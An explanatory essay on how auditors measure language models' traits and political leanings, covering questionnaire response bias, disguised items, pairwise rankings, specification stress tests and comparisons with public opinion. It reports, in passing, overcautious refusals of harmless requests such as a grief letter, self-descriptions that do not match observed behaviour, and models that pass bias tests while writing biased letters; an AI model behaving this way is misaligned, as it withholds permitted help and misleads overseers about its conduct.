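Suppose Model A's average answer is 4.1 to statements in favour of legalising assisted dying and 3.5 to statements against it. An auditor who used only the first set would conclude that the model supports legalisation. An auditor who used only the second would reverse the score to get 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, which looks like mild opposition. Solving the equations gives a trait score of 3.3 and a bias of 0.8, so Model A leans slightly towards legalisation and has a much stronger tendency to agree with statements.

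### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 models, 46 with open weights and ten proprietary. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken, and 24 came from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk, with data from 1,507 people. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation, with random variation switched off.

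The equations imply that if respondents to the personality questionnaire differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, so the two will correlate negatively. The correlation will be positive if respondents differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | Correlation among people | Correlation among models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
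| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences, where ρ is the correlation. For extraversion in models, that is (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations are still +0.55 to +0.74 without them.

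These percentages describe differences between respondents, so a bias share of 90% does not mean that 90% of any one model's score is bias. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, bias would account for all the differences in agreeableness scores, even though every model was agreeable. Shared strong traits probably aren't the main explanation here, because most of the models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint on all five traits.

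Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models did better, with correlations that were weaker but still positive, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people, which makes the models look worse. The median person seems the fairer comparison, because averaging thousands of people cancels out individual biases in opposite directions. The paper's title therefore fits the open models better than the best proprietary ones. The proprietary models date from spring 2026, and later ones may be even less biased.

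Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of pleasing the user by saying yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on logic questions, with some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

### High reliability from a bad habit

Response bias also distorts Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency. Under the equation above, the average covariance between two items on a long test, after flipping the reverse items, is about

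σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²

where σ_θ² is the variance of the trait across respondents and σ_b² that of the bias. On a forward-only test (p = 0), the bias counts in full and makes the items look as if they measure one thing. On a balanced test (p = ½) it drops out, and only a real trait can hold the items together.

The models followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. On tests with few or no reverse items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists normally take as a sign of a good test. On balanced tests it fell to around zero or below. This may be why alpha varied so widely across the authoritarianism questionnaires that Einwiller and colleagues gave to models.

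Meyer and colleagues repeated the test with different prompts and reversed answer scales, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. They also checked whether models were just misreading the word "not" in reverse items, but removing items with negations hardly changed the results for personality.

The gambling tasks were no better than the questionnaires, even though they record choices rather than self-descriptions. A model that tends to pick option B regardless of its content will look reckless whenever B is the riskier lottery. In one task, the position of the options also coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so that task cannot cleanly separate a position bias from a real attitude to losses.

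Finally, the team used the 14 instruments with both forward and reverse items to build two profiles of each model, one from each type of item. The two profiles often differed substantially, even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and they differed more for risk than for personality. A vendor could therefore make a model look cautious by choosing which items to use, without changing the model.

### Questions that models can see through

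Balanced keying removes one artefact, but a model may also recognise what a questionnaire is about and answer accordingly. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on two questionnaires about values and two about personality. They also used 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and people seeking advice, each with five possible replies, as a comparison closer to everyday use. Earlier work with 681 people had established which values and traits the replies expressed. The team calculated how probable each reply was under each model and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits.

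Two questionnaires about the same thing ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. In people, the two are somewhat related, since participants tended to identify with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

The models could usually identify which trait a questionnaire item was testing. Given an item and the definition of a trait, they scored 0.69 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means perfect recognition, compared with 0.09 for the everyday requests and replies. It is easy to guess that "has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness, and a model trained to be helpful may give the agreeable answer each time.

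Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting all 84 items from the two longer questionnaires to make it less obvious which value or trait each item targeted. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who "keeps a conversation going" when everyone else has nothing left to say. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on the targeted value or trait.

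| Questionnaire | Original items | Rewritten items | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, 44 items | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| Values, 40 items | 53% | 43% | 23% |

The personality result fell in all eight models, which is good evidence that obvious wording had made the answers look more consistent. The values result fell in only five of the eight, and chance could explain the average drop. This was a weak test, though, because the rewriting barely disguised the values items, lowering the models' recognition score only from 0.70 to 0.63. Some structure remained in both questionnaires, and the rewritten versions agreed somewhat better with the everyday replies than the originals did.

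Song and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original values items, tuning raised the share of variation explained by the target value from 42% to 61%. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 45%. Training seems to have strengthened the models' answers mainly where the purpose of a question was easy to see, although four pairs are too few to be sure.

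The everyday measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to fixed replies that somebody else wrote, and the model might never write any of them itself. A low correlation between questionnaire scores and these probabilities is therefore weaker evidence against the questionnaires than a mismatch between the scores and what models actually write.

### Low sexism scores and biased letters

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and examined what the models wrote in a realistic task paired with each test. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people whose requests differed only in the word "white" or "black". For morality,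 the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

Small punctuation changes made little difference to most test answers, and rewording the items changed the models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test when the options were reversed.

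The tests agreed roughly as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.47), and those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (r = −0.37). With only 17 models, a correlation has to pass about ±0.48 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so each result is only suggestive. Two tests can also agree because the same response bias affects both.

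The scores did not predict behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, correlations between test scores and task behaviour were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism test, but its letters had the highest sexism score. On an index of income, employment and similar indicators, the neighbourhoods that Qwen 2.5 72B recommended to white users were 3.2 points better off than those it recommended to Black users. The gap for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.9. Larger models within a family tended to have bigger housing gaps but lower scores on the racism test.

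One likely reason is that developers have trained models to avoid obvious traps such as the statement "Women are too easily offended", and a request for a reference letter doesn't look like one. A buyer who relied on the test scores could choose the model that writes worse letters.

The letters are an imperfect criterion, though. The models' scores ran only from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping, and varied between runs of the same model, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The list of words that count as stereotypically feminine also includes "him" and "her". English uses "her" for women where it uses both "him" and "his" for men, so a letter about a woman can score as more stereotyped because of grammar alone. The housing result doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

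### A questionnaire written for models

These tests may fail because they ask models about human life. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for software. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids this problem by using 300 items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. About half of the direct statements were reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

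The answers formed five stable factors, including guardedness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93, which is excellent by the usual internal standards. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

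Replacing the human vocabulary does not close the gap between models' stated and shown behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, which puts models in concrete situations, also found this gap.

### Where personality tests do work

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the best case for these tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 18 models the same 300-item personality questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues later used, along with a shorter one and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. To get varied responses from each model, they put a short description of a person, such as "I like to remodel homes", before each item and varied the instructions. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

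Models without instruction tuning failed the validity tests. For GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, however, scores on the two personality questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. Scores for different traits were also reasonably distinct, and most related tests correlated with them as they do in people.

Next, the team used adjectives such as "talkative" to prompt models to show a trait at one of nine strengths, and had four of the models write social media posts. The models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the personality that a separate program detected in the posts, compared with 0.38 for people.

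Response bias can't easily explain these findings. The longer questionnaire is nearly balanced, so bias alone would produce an alpha near zero, but several models had alphas above 0.9. When a capable model plays a character, its answers follow the content of the questions.

But the variation came from the characters the model was told to play. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model playing many people, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared many models with no assigned character. GPT-4o can respond like an extravert on request and still have no measurable extraversion of its own, much as an actor's performance as Hamlet reveals little about whether the actor is indecisive. Comparing the 0.67 with the human figure also favors the model, because the same adjectives drove both its questionnaire answers and its posts, whereas nobody had told the people how extraverted to be.

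The findings therefore conflict less than the titles suggest. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits its claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations". The findings still conflict on how far an assigned role affects text other than questionnaire answers. Song and colleagues gave models demographic roles, such as an elderly person or a conservative, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in a European survey. Questionnaire answers generally shifted in the same direction as the human differences, but the probabilities of everyday replies did not. The results could differ because a label such as "conservative" is a vaguer instruction than "extremely talkative", or because rating fixed replies is a different task from writing new ones.

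These results are a reason for auditors to test the product with its system prompt. If an operator gives Model A a warm, talkative persona, a questionnaire might show whether the model has adopted it, but would not show how the model behaves without a persona.

### Dispositions that the questionnaires miss

Models can have dispositions that their descriptions of themselves fail to capture. In Contreras's study, people and AI judges rated the models' behaviour, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with each other. They could hardly have agreed that much if the models all behaved alike, yet the models' self-descriptions did not capture the differences.

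Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found stable differences without using questionnaires about the self. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is, and repeated every rating five times. They then split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what all the models agree on. The "model" part is response bias, such as a model rating every word a point too high. The "model × word" part is the consistent difference between how one model rates a particular word and how the others rate it. For example, a model that rated only "inheritance" and "duty" a point too high would be responding to those words.

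On average, the third part accounted for 16.9% of the variation, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for how masculine or feminine it is. Simulated data without model-specific differences never produced more than 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one scale also helped predict its peculiarities on the others. So something besides bias is stable in these models, but Kriegmair and Wulff have not shown that it affects what models do for users.

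Even response bias is a disposition in the ordinary sense, though it is a mistake to call it neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of test. Such a bias would matter a great deal if a hospital used the model to rate patients' pain on a scale from 1 to 10.

If a disposition is defined as an average over a stated range of situations, a model can have one without having an inner trait. If Model A favours legalisation in 30% of its replies to a fair sample of requests, that figure holds whether the cause is something like a belief, a pattern in the training data or a quirk of wording. Saying that Model A has a trait is a further claim, with implications for how it will behave outside the sample. Questionnaires rely on that further claim, because people use them to learn how Model A will behave in other tasks.

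### What a trait score has to pass

Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, that there is no point in setting rules "if you don’t know what you’re measuring". A trait score should pass six checks before an auditor uses it.

1. The score should hold up on a balanced test. The auditor should reverse-key about half the items and report the bias next to the trait. If forward and reverse items place Model A on opposite sides of the midpoint, as in the example above, a single score is misleading.
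2. The score should survive changes of format, such as reversed answer options and reworded items. Reversing the options throughout is a good check, but Meyer and colleagues found that it doesn't remove the bias.
3. The score should survive items whose purpose is hard to guess. A large drop after rewriting suggests that the model was responding to the label.
4. A different method should give a similar result. The auditor could compare fixed options with free text, which predicted behaviour much better in the authoritarianism study.
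5. The score should predict behaviour in the buyer's own tasks, across enough models to rule out chance. People should rate at least some of that behaviour. On one of Contreras's factors, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings of AI judges but only 0.18 with those of people, so a check that used only AI judges would have looked much too good.
6. The auditor should repeat the checks with the system prompt and model version that the buyer will use.

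The fifth check is the hardest, and it may make the questionnaire unnecessary, because an auditor who already has a good sample of Model A's replies to patients can report on those directly. A validated questionnaire would be useful mainly for screening later versions with less effort, and the auditor would collect a new sample of replies whenever the score changed.

A score that passes only the first four checks supports a description of how Model A answers questionnaires and a comparison with Model B on the same items. A score must also pass the last two checks to support a clause requiring Model A to be impartial with patients.

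## Ranking models against each other

An auditor can compare two models without a questionnaire by showing a judge, either a person or another model, their replies side by side and asking which reply shows more of a given tendency. The judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5. Social scientists already score texts this way. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores from people's paired comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) used paired judgements from crowdworkers to rank 100 arguments by political position.

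### From wins to scores

Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer the same questions about whether to legalise assisted dying, and each reply either favours legalisation or doesn't. The judge compares two models' replies and picks the one that favours it more. The auditor excludes ties, where both replies favour legalisation or neither does, and collects 300 decisive comparisons for each pair of models. X beats Y in 200, Y beats Z in 200, and X beats Z in 240.

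The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into a score s for each model:

P(i over j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

The odds that i beats j are therefore exp(s_i − s_j). X beat Y by two to one, so s_X − s_Y is ln 2, or 0.69, and s_Y − s_Z is also 0.69. If Z's score is 0, Y's is 0.69 and X's is 1.39. These scores predict that X will beat Z by four to one, which matches the result of the third pairing. Real results rarely fit so neatly, so software looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable. The curve is the same as in item response theory with a slope of 1, but with a rival model in place of the question.

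### A scale without a zero

Giving Z a score of 0 was arbitrary, because this scale, like that of θ, has no natural zero. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each term in the formula by exp(c), and that factor cancels. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sets the zero point by making the scores add up to zero. Here, that gives X 0.69, Y 0 and Z −0.69, so Y is average for this group but not necessarily neutral. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where people vote on models' replies, sets the average at 1,000 and calls that number only a reference point.

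The missing zero does the most harm when every model moves in the same direction.

| Model | Replies that favour legalisation, 2025 | Replies that favour legalisation, 2026 | Score in both years, with Z at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Y | 33% | 67% | 0.69 |
| Z | 20% | 50% | 0 |

In 2025, X favours legalisation and Y doesn't in 33% of comparisons (0.50 × 0.67), and the reverse happens in 17%. In 2026 the figures are 27% and 13%, again two to one. Each model favours legalisation at least 30 percentage points more often in 2026, but the scores and the ranking are the same, so a regulator who saw only the scores would miss the change.

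The auditor can fix this by storing the 2025 replies and entering them in the 2026 comparisons. X's new replies would beat its old ones four to one. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, similarly compares each new model only with a frozen set of 20 anchor models, so other newcomers can't affect its score. Frozen replies can show that a model has moved, but not where neutral is. To set a zero point, the auditor could add a reply that campaigners on both sides accept as neutral. The zero point would then depend on their agreement.

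Changes on a scale without a zero also can't be meaningfully expressed as percentages. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's GPT-5 models reduced bias by 30% compared with earlier ones. That percentage is meaningful because OpenAI's grader scores each answer for specific faults, and a zero means it found none. On a Bradley-Terry scale, a fall from 1.39 to 0.97 is a 30% reduction, but if 5 is added to every score, the same fall is a 7% reduction.

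### What the judges and the pool have to supply

Ranking models by a single score assumes that all the judges are judging the same quality. One judge may rate a reply as more in favour of legalisation because it emphasises personal choice, and another because it includes fewer safeguards. *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge each other against a written set of principles, accounts for this by giving each model several coordinates and each judge a set of weights. Suppose model X scores 2 on personal choice and 0 on dropping safeguards, while model Y scores 0 and 1. A judge who looks only at choice will pick X 88% of the time, and one who looks only at safeguards will pick Y 73% of the time, so which model ranks first depends on the mix of judges. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a single political axis is not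 enough to describe how models lean. Judges may also be swayed by length or formatting, and *What Wins a Vote?* adds those differences to the formula to account for this.

The formula also assumes that the judges' choices don't go in circles, but it produces scores even when they do. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, every model wins half its comparisons. The best-fitting scores are then equal, so the table shows a three-way tie even though every pairing had a clear winner. The auditor should publish the results of each pairing next to the scores. When the judges are models, some of the inconsistency arises because they tend to favour the first or second reply. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects for that before fitting any scores.

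Like θ, the scores depend on which models are in the pool. If the scores must still add up to zero, adding a fourth model that beats X by four to one lowers Y's score from 0 to −0.52. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can also change which model ranks first.

Finally, a league table suggests that higher is better, or at least that everyone agrees which end is better, as they do in chess. In a ranking by support for assisted dying, a campaigner for legalisation may take a model's first place as a recommendation, while an opponent may take it as a warning. A buyer who wants a neutral assistant would look for the middle of the scale, which can't be identified from the ranking.

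### Twelve models and 300,000 dilemmas

Researchers can also study where models disagree, without deciding which model is better. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to look for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The work was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. They then had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests, and most of the analysis uses a varied subset of about 300,000.

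One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Zhang and colleagues write in a blog post about the study that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the team used this scale to score all twelve replies on both values. The measure of disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

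D = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

The team counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. D is exactly 1.5 when six models score 6 and the other six score 3. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and the divergence was much wider on more than 70,000.

The team checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification to find out whether disagreement points to faults in a specification. Three judge models voted on whether each reply complied. All five models failed together on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. Disagreement should have made joint failure less likely, because five very different replies are more likely to include at least one that complies. In some cases no reply could easily have complied, since the specification told models both to assume good intentions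 and to withhold risky information.

The link between disagreement and breaches is weaker evidence of bad drafting than it first appears, because a provocative request could cause both even if the specification were perfectly clear. The judges also differed in strictness, with Claude 4 Sonnet flagging 48.1% of replies and OpenAI's o3 flagging 35.5%. On 17.9% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five passed, so models can differ considerably without breaking the rules.

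Looking for disagreement also misses anything the models do unanimously. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a breach because, under the specification, models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Many people would defend the refusal. D was low, so the team found the case only by comparing the replies with a written rule.

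### Ten thousand Americans as judges

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge models' answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics. The respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. An answer that respondents on average consider unslanted therefore provides a zero point, which a Bradley-Terry ranking lacks.

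*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. Respondents saw one answer supporting abolition of the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. It didn't mention victims' families. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, respondents saw less slant and rated the answers as better.

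The team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that xAI's Grok now ranked as the most left-leaning and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a leftward slant in three of the five models. An auditor would need the scores from both rounds to tell whether the change at the top of the ranking came from OpenAI's models moving towards the centre or Grok moving away from it.

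The study's zero point is based on American opinion in 2025. An answer defending free public healthcare might seem slanted in Texas but ordinary in Manchester, so a British buyer would need British judges. Hall also acknowledges that an answer users find neutral may be factually wrong.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) raises the different objection that an answer can have no slant and still not win approval from people on opposing sides. It therefore groups raters by their position on the issue, whereas earlier work grouped them by party. Grouping by position would suit an issue like assisted dying, on which British members of Parliament voted by conscience rather than on party instructions.

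### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, leaned left more often than not, although their makers position them as conservative.

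*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with two of the models. The *Post* had told models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The critique removed these instructions in stages. It then dropped questions on fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and kept those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

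| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeat without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gives a larger share of one-sided answers than Claude in every row, so the order of the two models seems reliable, but the shares themselves do not. Removing the instructions lowered GPT-5.5's share by 46 percentage points, more than the 37-point gap between the two models in the *Post*'s result.

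A Bradley-Terry ranking would have hidden almost all of that drop. In the *Post*'s result, the odds of a one-sided answer are 4 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Claude, a ratio of 5.2. Without the instructions, they are 0.52 and 0.10, a ratio of 5.0. If a judge compared randomly drawn answers and set aside ties, GPT-5.5 would be the more one-sided model in 84% of comparisons with the instructions and 83% without them.

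Counting arguments can also miss a lean, because a model can mention both sides and still favour one. The critique therefore had two newer models grade the answers more strictly. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. If any lean at all matters, the *Post*'s description of GPT-5.5 is more accurate than it appears from the 15.8% figure.

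Gemini was the least slanted of the major models in both the *Post*'s test and the American respondents' judgments. Because the methods differ so much, this agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Respondents in 2025 placed DeepSeek's models close to neutral, but The Decoder lists DeepSeek with OpenAI as having the strongest left-leaning bias in the *Post*'s test. The model versions and the measures both changed between the two studies, so either change could explain the difference.

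### Outliers, new versions and where to look first

Zhang and colleagues call a reply an outlier if its score differs by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. They need this separate rule because D stays low when only one model differs from the rest. If eleven models have the same score, the twelfth must be 6 points away for D to reach 1.5.

Grok 4 produced the most outliers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second most, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok 4 tended to comply where other models held back, for example by telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refuse requests that other models treated as harmless. For example, it and two other Claude models declined to write a grieving user a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father.

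The rule's results also depend on which models are in the pool. If all five Claude models gave the same unusual reply, each would differ from only seven others, and none would count as an outlier. Grok had no other model from its family in the pool, so it couldn't avoid being counted as an outlier in this way. That can't fully explain its total, because Gemini was also the only model from its family and didn't stand out.

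Being an outlier is not a fault in itself. Some people would find the letter from the dead father comforting and others would find it disturbing, and the number of models that write it doesn't show who is right. Agreement among models is weak evidence of good behaviour, because developers train them on much of the same text and often by similar methods. If eleven models refuse to tell a woman with months to live what the law on assisted dying allows, and Model A tells her accurately, the outlier is the only model that helped her. An auditor who calls an outlier a fault has to point to a rule that the reply broke or a value that it offends.

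Outliers are still a good place to start reading. An auditor who can't read 300,000 replies can begin with those where Model A differs most from the other models, and add a random sample of the rest to catch faults that all the models share.

A ranking could easily check a contract clause requiring Model A to lean no further than the other bidders' models, but Model A could still comply if all the models drifted the same way. The health service would learn more by comparing each new version of Model A with stored replies from the version it approved. If nothing has changed, the new version should win about half of the decisive comparisons, give or take ten percentage points for 100 comparisons. If it wins 80 of the 100, it has changed, and staff should review its replies before patients use it.

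## Comparison with what a population thinks

A ranking can show that Model A favours legalising assisted dying more often than Model B, but not how far either model's answers are from the views of the people it will advise. A survey of those people can show this distance by serving as an anchor, an outside reference point for interpreting a score. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults in England and Wales whether Parliament should legalise assisted dying, and 60% say yes and 40% say no. Auditors then ask Model A the same question many times and compare its share of yes answers with 60%.

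OpinionQA, an early test of models' opinions by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), gave several models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of different groups of Americans. Newer studies often use realistic requests instead, because a model's choice among fixed options predicts little about what it writes in its own words.

### Three ways to match a 60–40 split

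A model can match the majority by giving the answer most people give, or match the spread of opinion by giving each answer as often as people do. If 60% of people say yes to a question and 40% say no, a model that always says yes agrees with the majority every time but says yes 40 points more often than the public. A model that says yes 60% of the time matches the spread exactly, but it contradicts the majority in four replies out of ten, and two people who ask it the same question may get opposite answers by chance.

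Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a different standard, "maximum equal approval", based on what people think of a reply rather than how they would answer the question themselves. A reply to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. A reply that sets out the case for each side might meet this standard, but it would match neither the majority's answer nor the public's mixture of answers. If auditors counted such a reply as half a yes, a model that always replied this way would score 50%, ten points from the public.

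Stray also rejected defining neutrality as having no effect on users' opinions. Developers could train a model until conversations with it left voting intentions unchanged, but the model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change someone's mind.

### Who approves of a balanced reply

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which Stray wrote with colleagues, turns the proposal into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of reply y. A reply is on the "frontier" if no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral reply is then

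y* = the reply on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The team sorted 7,434 Americans into sides on 20 issues, using a standard survey question for each, such as whether abortion should be legal. Each participant rated one reply on each of four issues, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some replies were five models' ordinary answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. For the others, the team told GPT-5.4 to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph.

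| Kind of reply | Average approval, liberal side | Average approval, conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal case only | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Conservative case only | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4's ordinary reply | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1's ordinary reply | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Grok's row shows why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides approved of its replies almost equally, but both liked the balanced replies better. Of the eight kinds of reply, the balanced one came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues.

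The reply that a majority likes best may not have the highest average approval across the whole population. If liberals make up 60% of a population, the liberal reply gets an average approval of 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.47, or 0.64, while the balanced reply gets 0.69. At these approval rates, the liberal reply would have the higher average only if liberals made up more than about 78% of the population.

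Approval fell by less than 10% on average when people got a balanced reply instead of one that agreed with them, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Assisted dying may be more like abortion than like the minimum wage in this respect, so the health service would need its own survey, with more raters per issue. The study had about 90 ratings from each side for each kind of reply on each issue. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the sides has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

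### Questionnaire statements turned into dilemmas

Google Research's *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compares models with people on everyday advice. The team collected 332 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, then removed duplicates and filler, leaving 260. It also dropped those that cannot become advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and rewrote the remaining 155 as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so.

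A language model wrote 16 dilemmas for each recommendation, each with one action that fitted the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the team kept the 2,262 (out of 2,480) that all three accepted. To test the checkers, the team paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and Britain, then chose the better action.

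Next, 25 models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words, and another model recorded which action each reply recommended. The team measured misalignment as

gap(s) = |H(s) − M(s)|

where H(s) is the percentage of people who chose the action that shows the trait in dilemma s, and M(s) is the percentage of the model's replies that recommended it. If four people in ten would confront a colleague and a model recommends it in 19 of 20 replies, the gap is |40 − 95|, or 55 points.

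When people were evenly divided on a dilemma, many models had a gap close to 50 points, the largest possible with an even split. On average, more than 91% of a model's replies to such a dilemma recommended the same action. Google's announcement of *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* calls this overconfidence.

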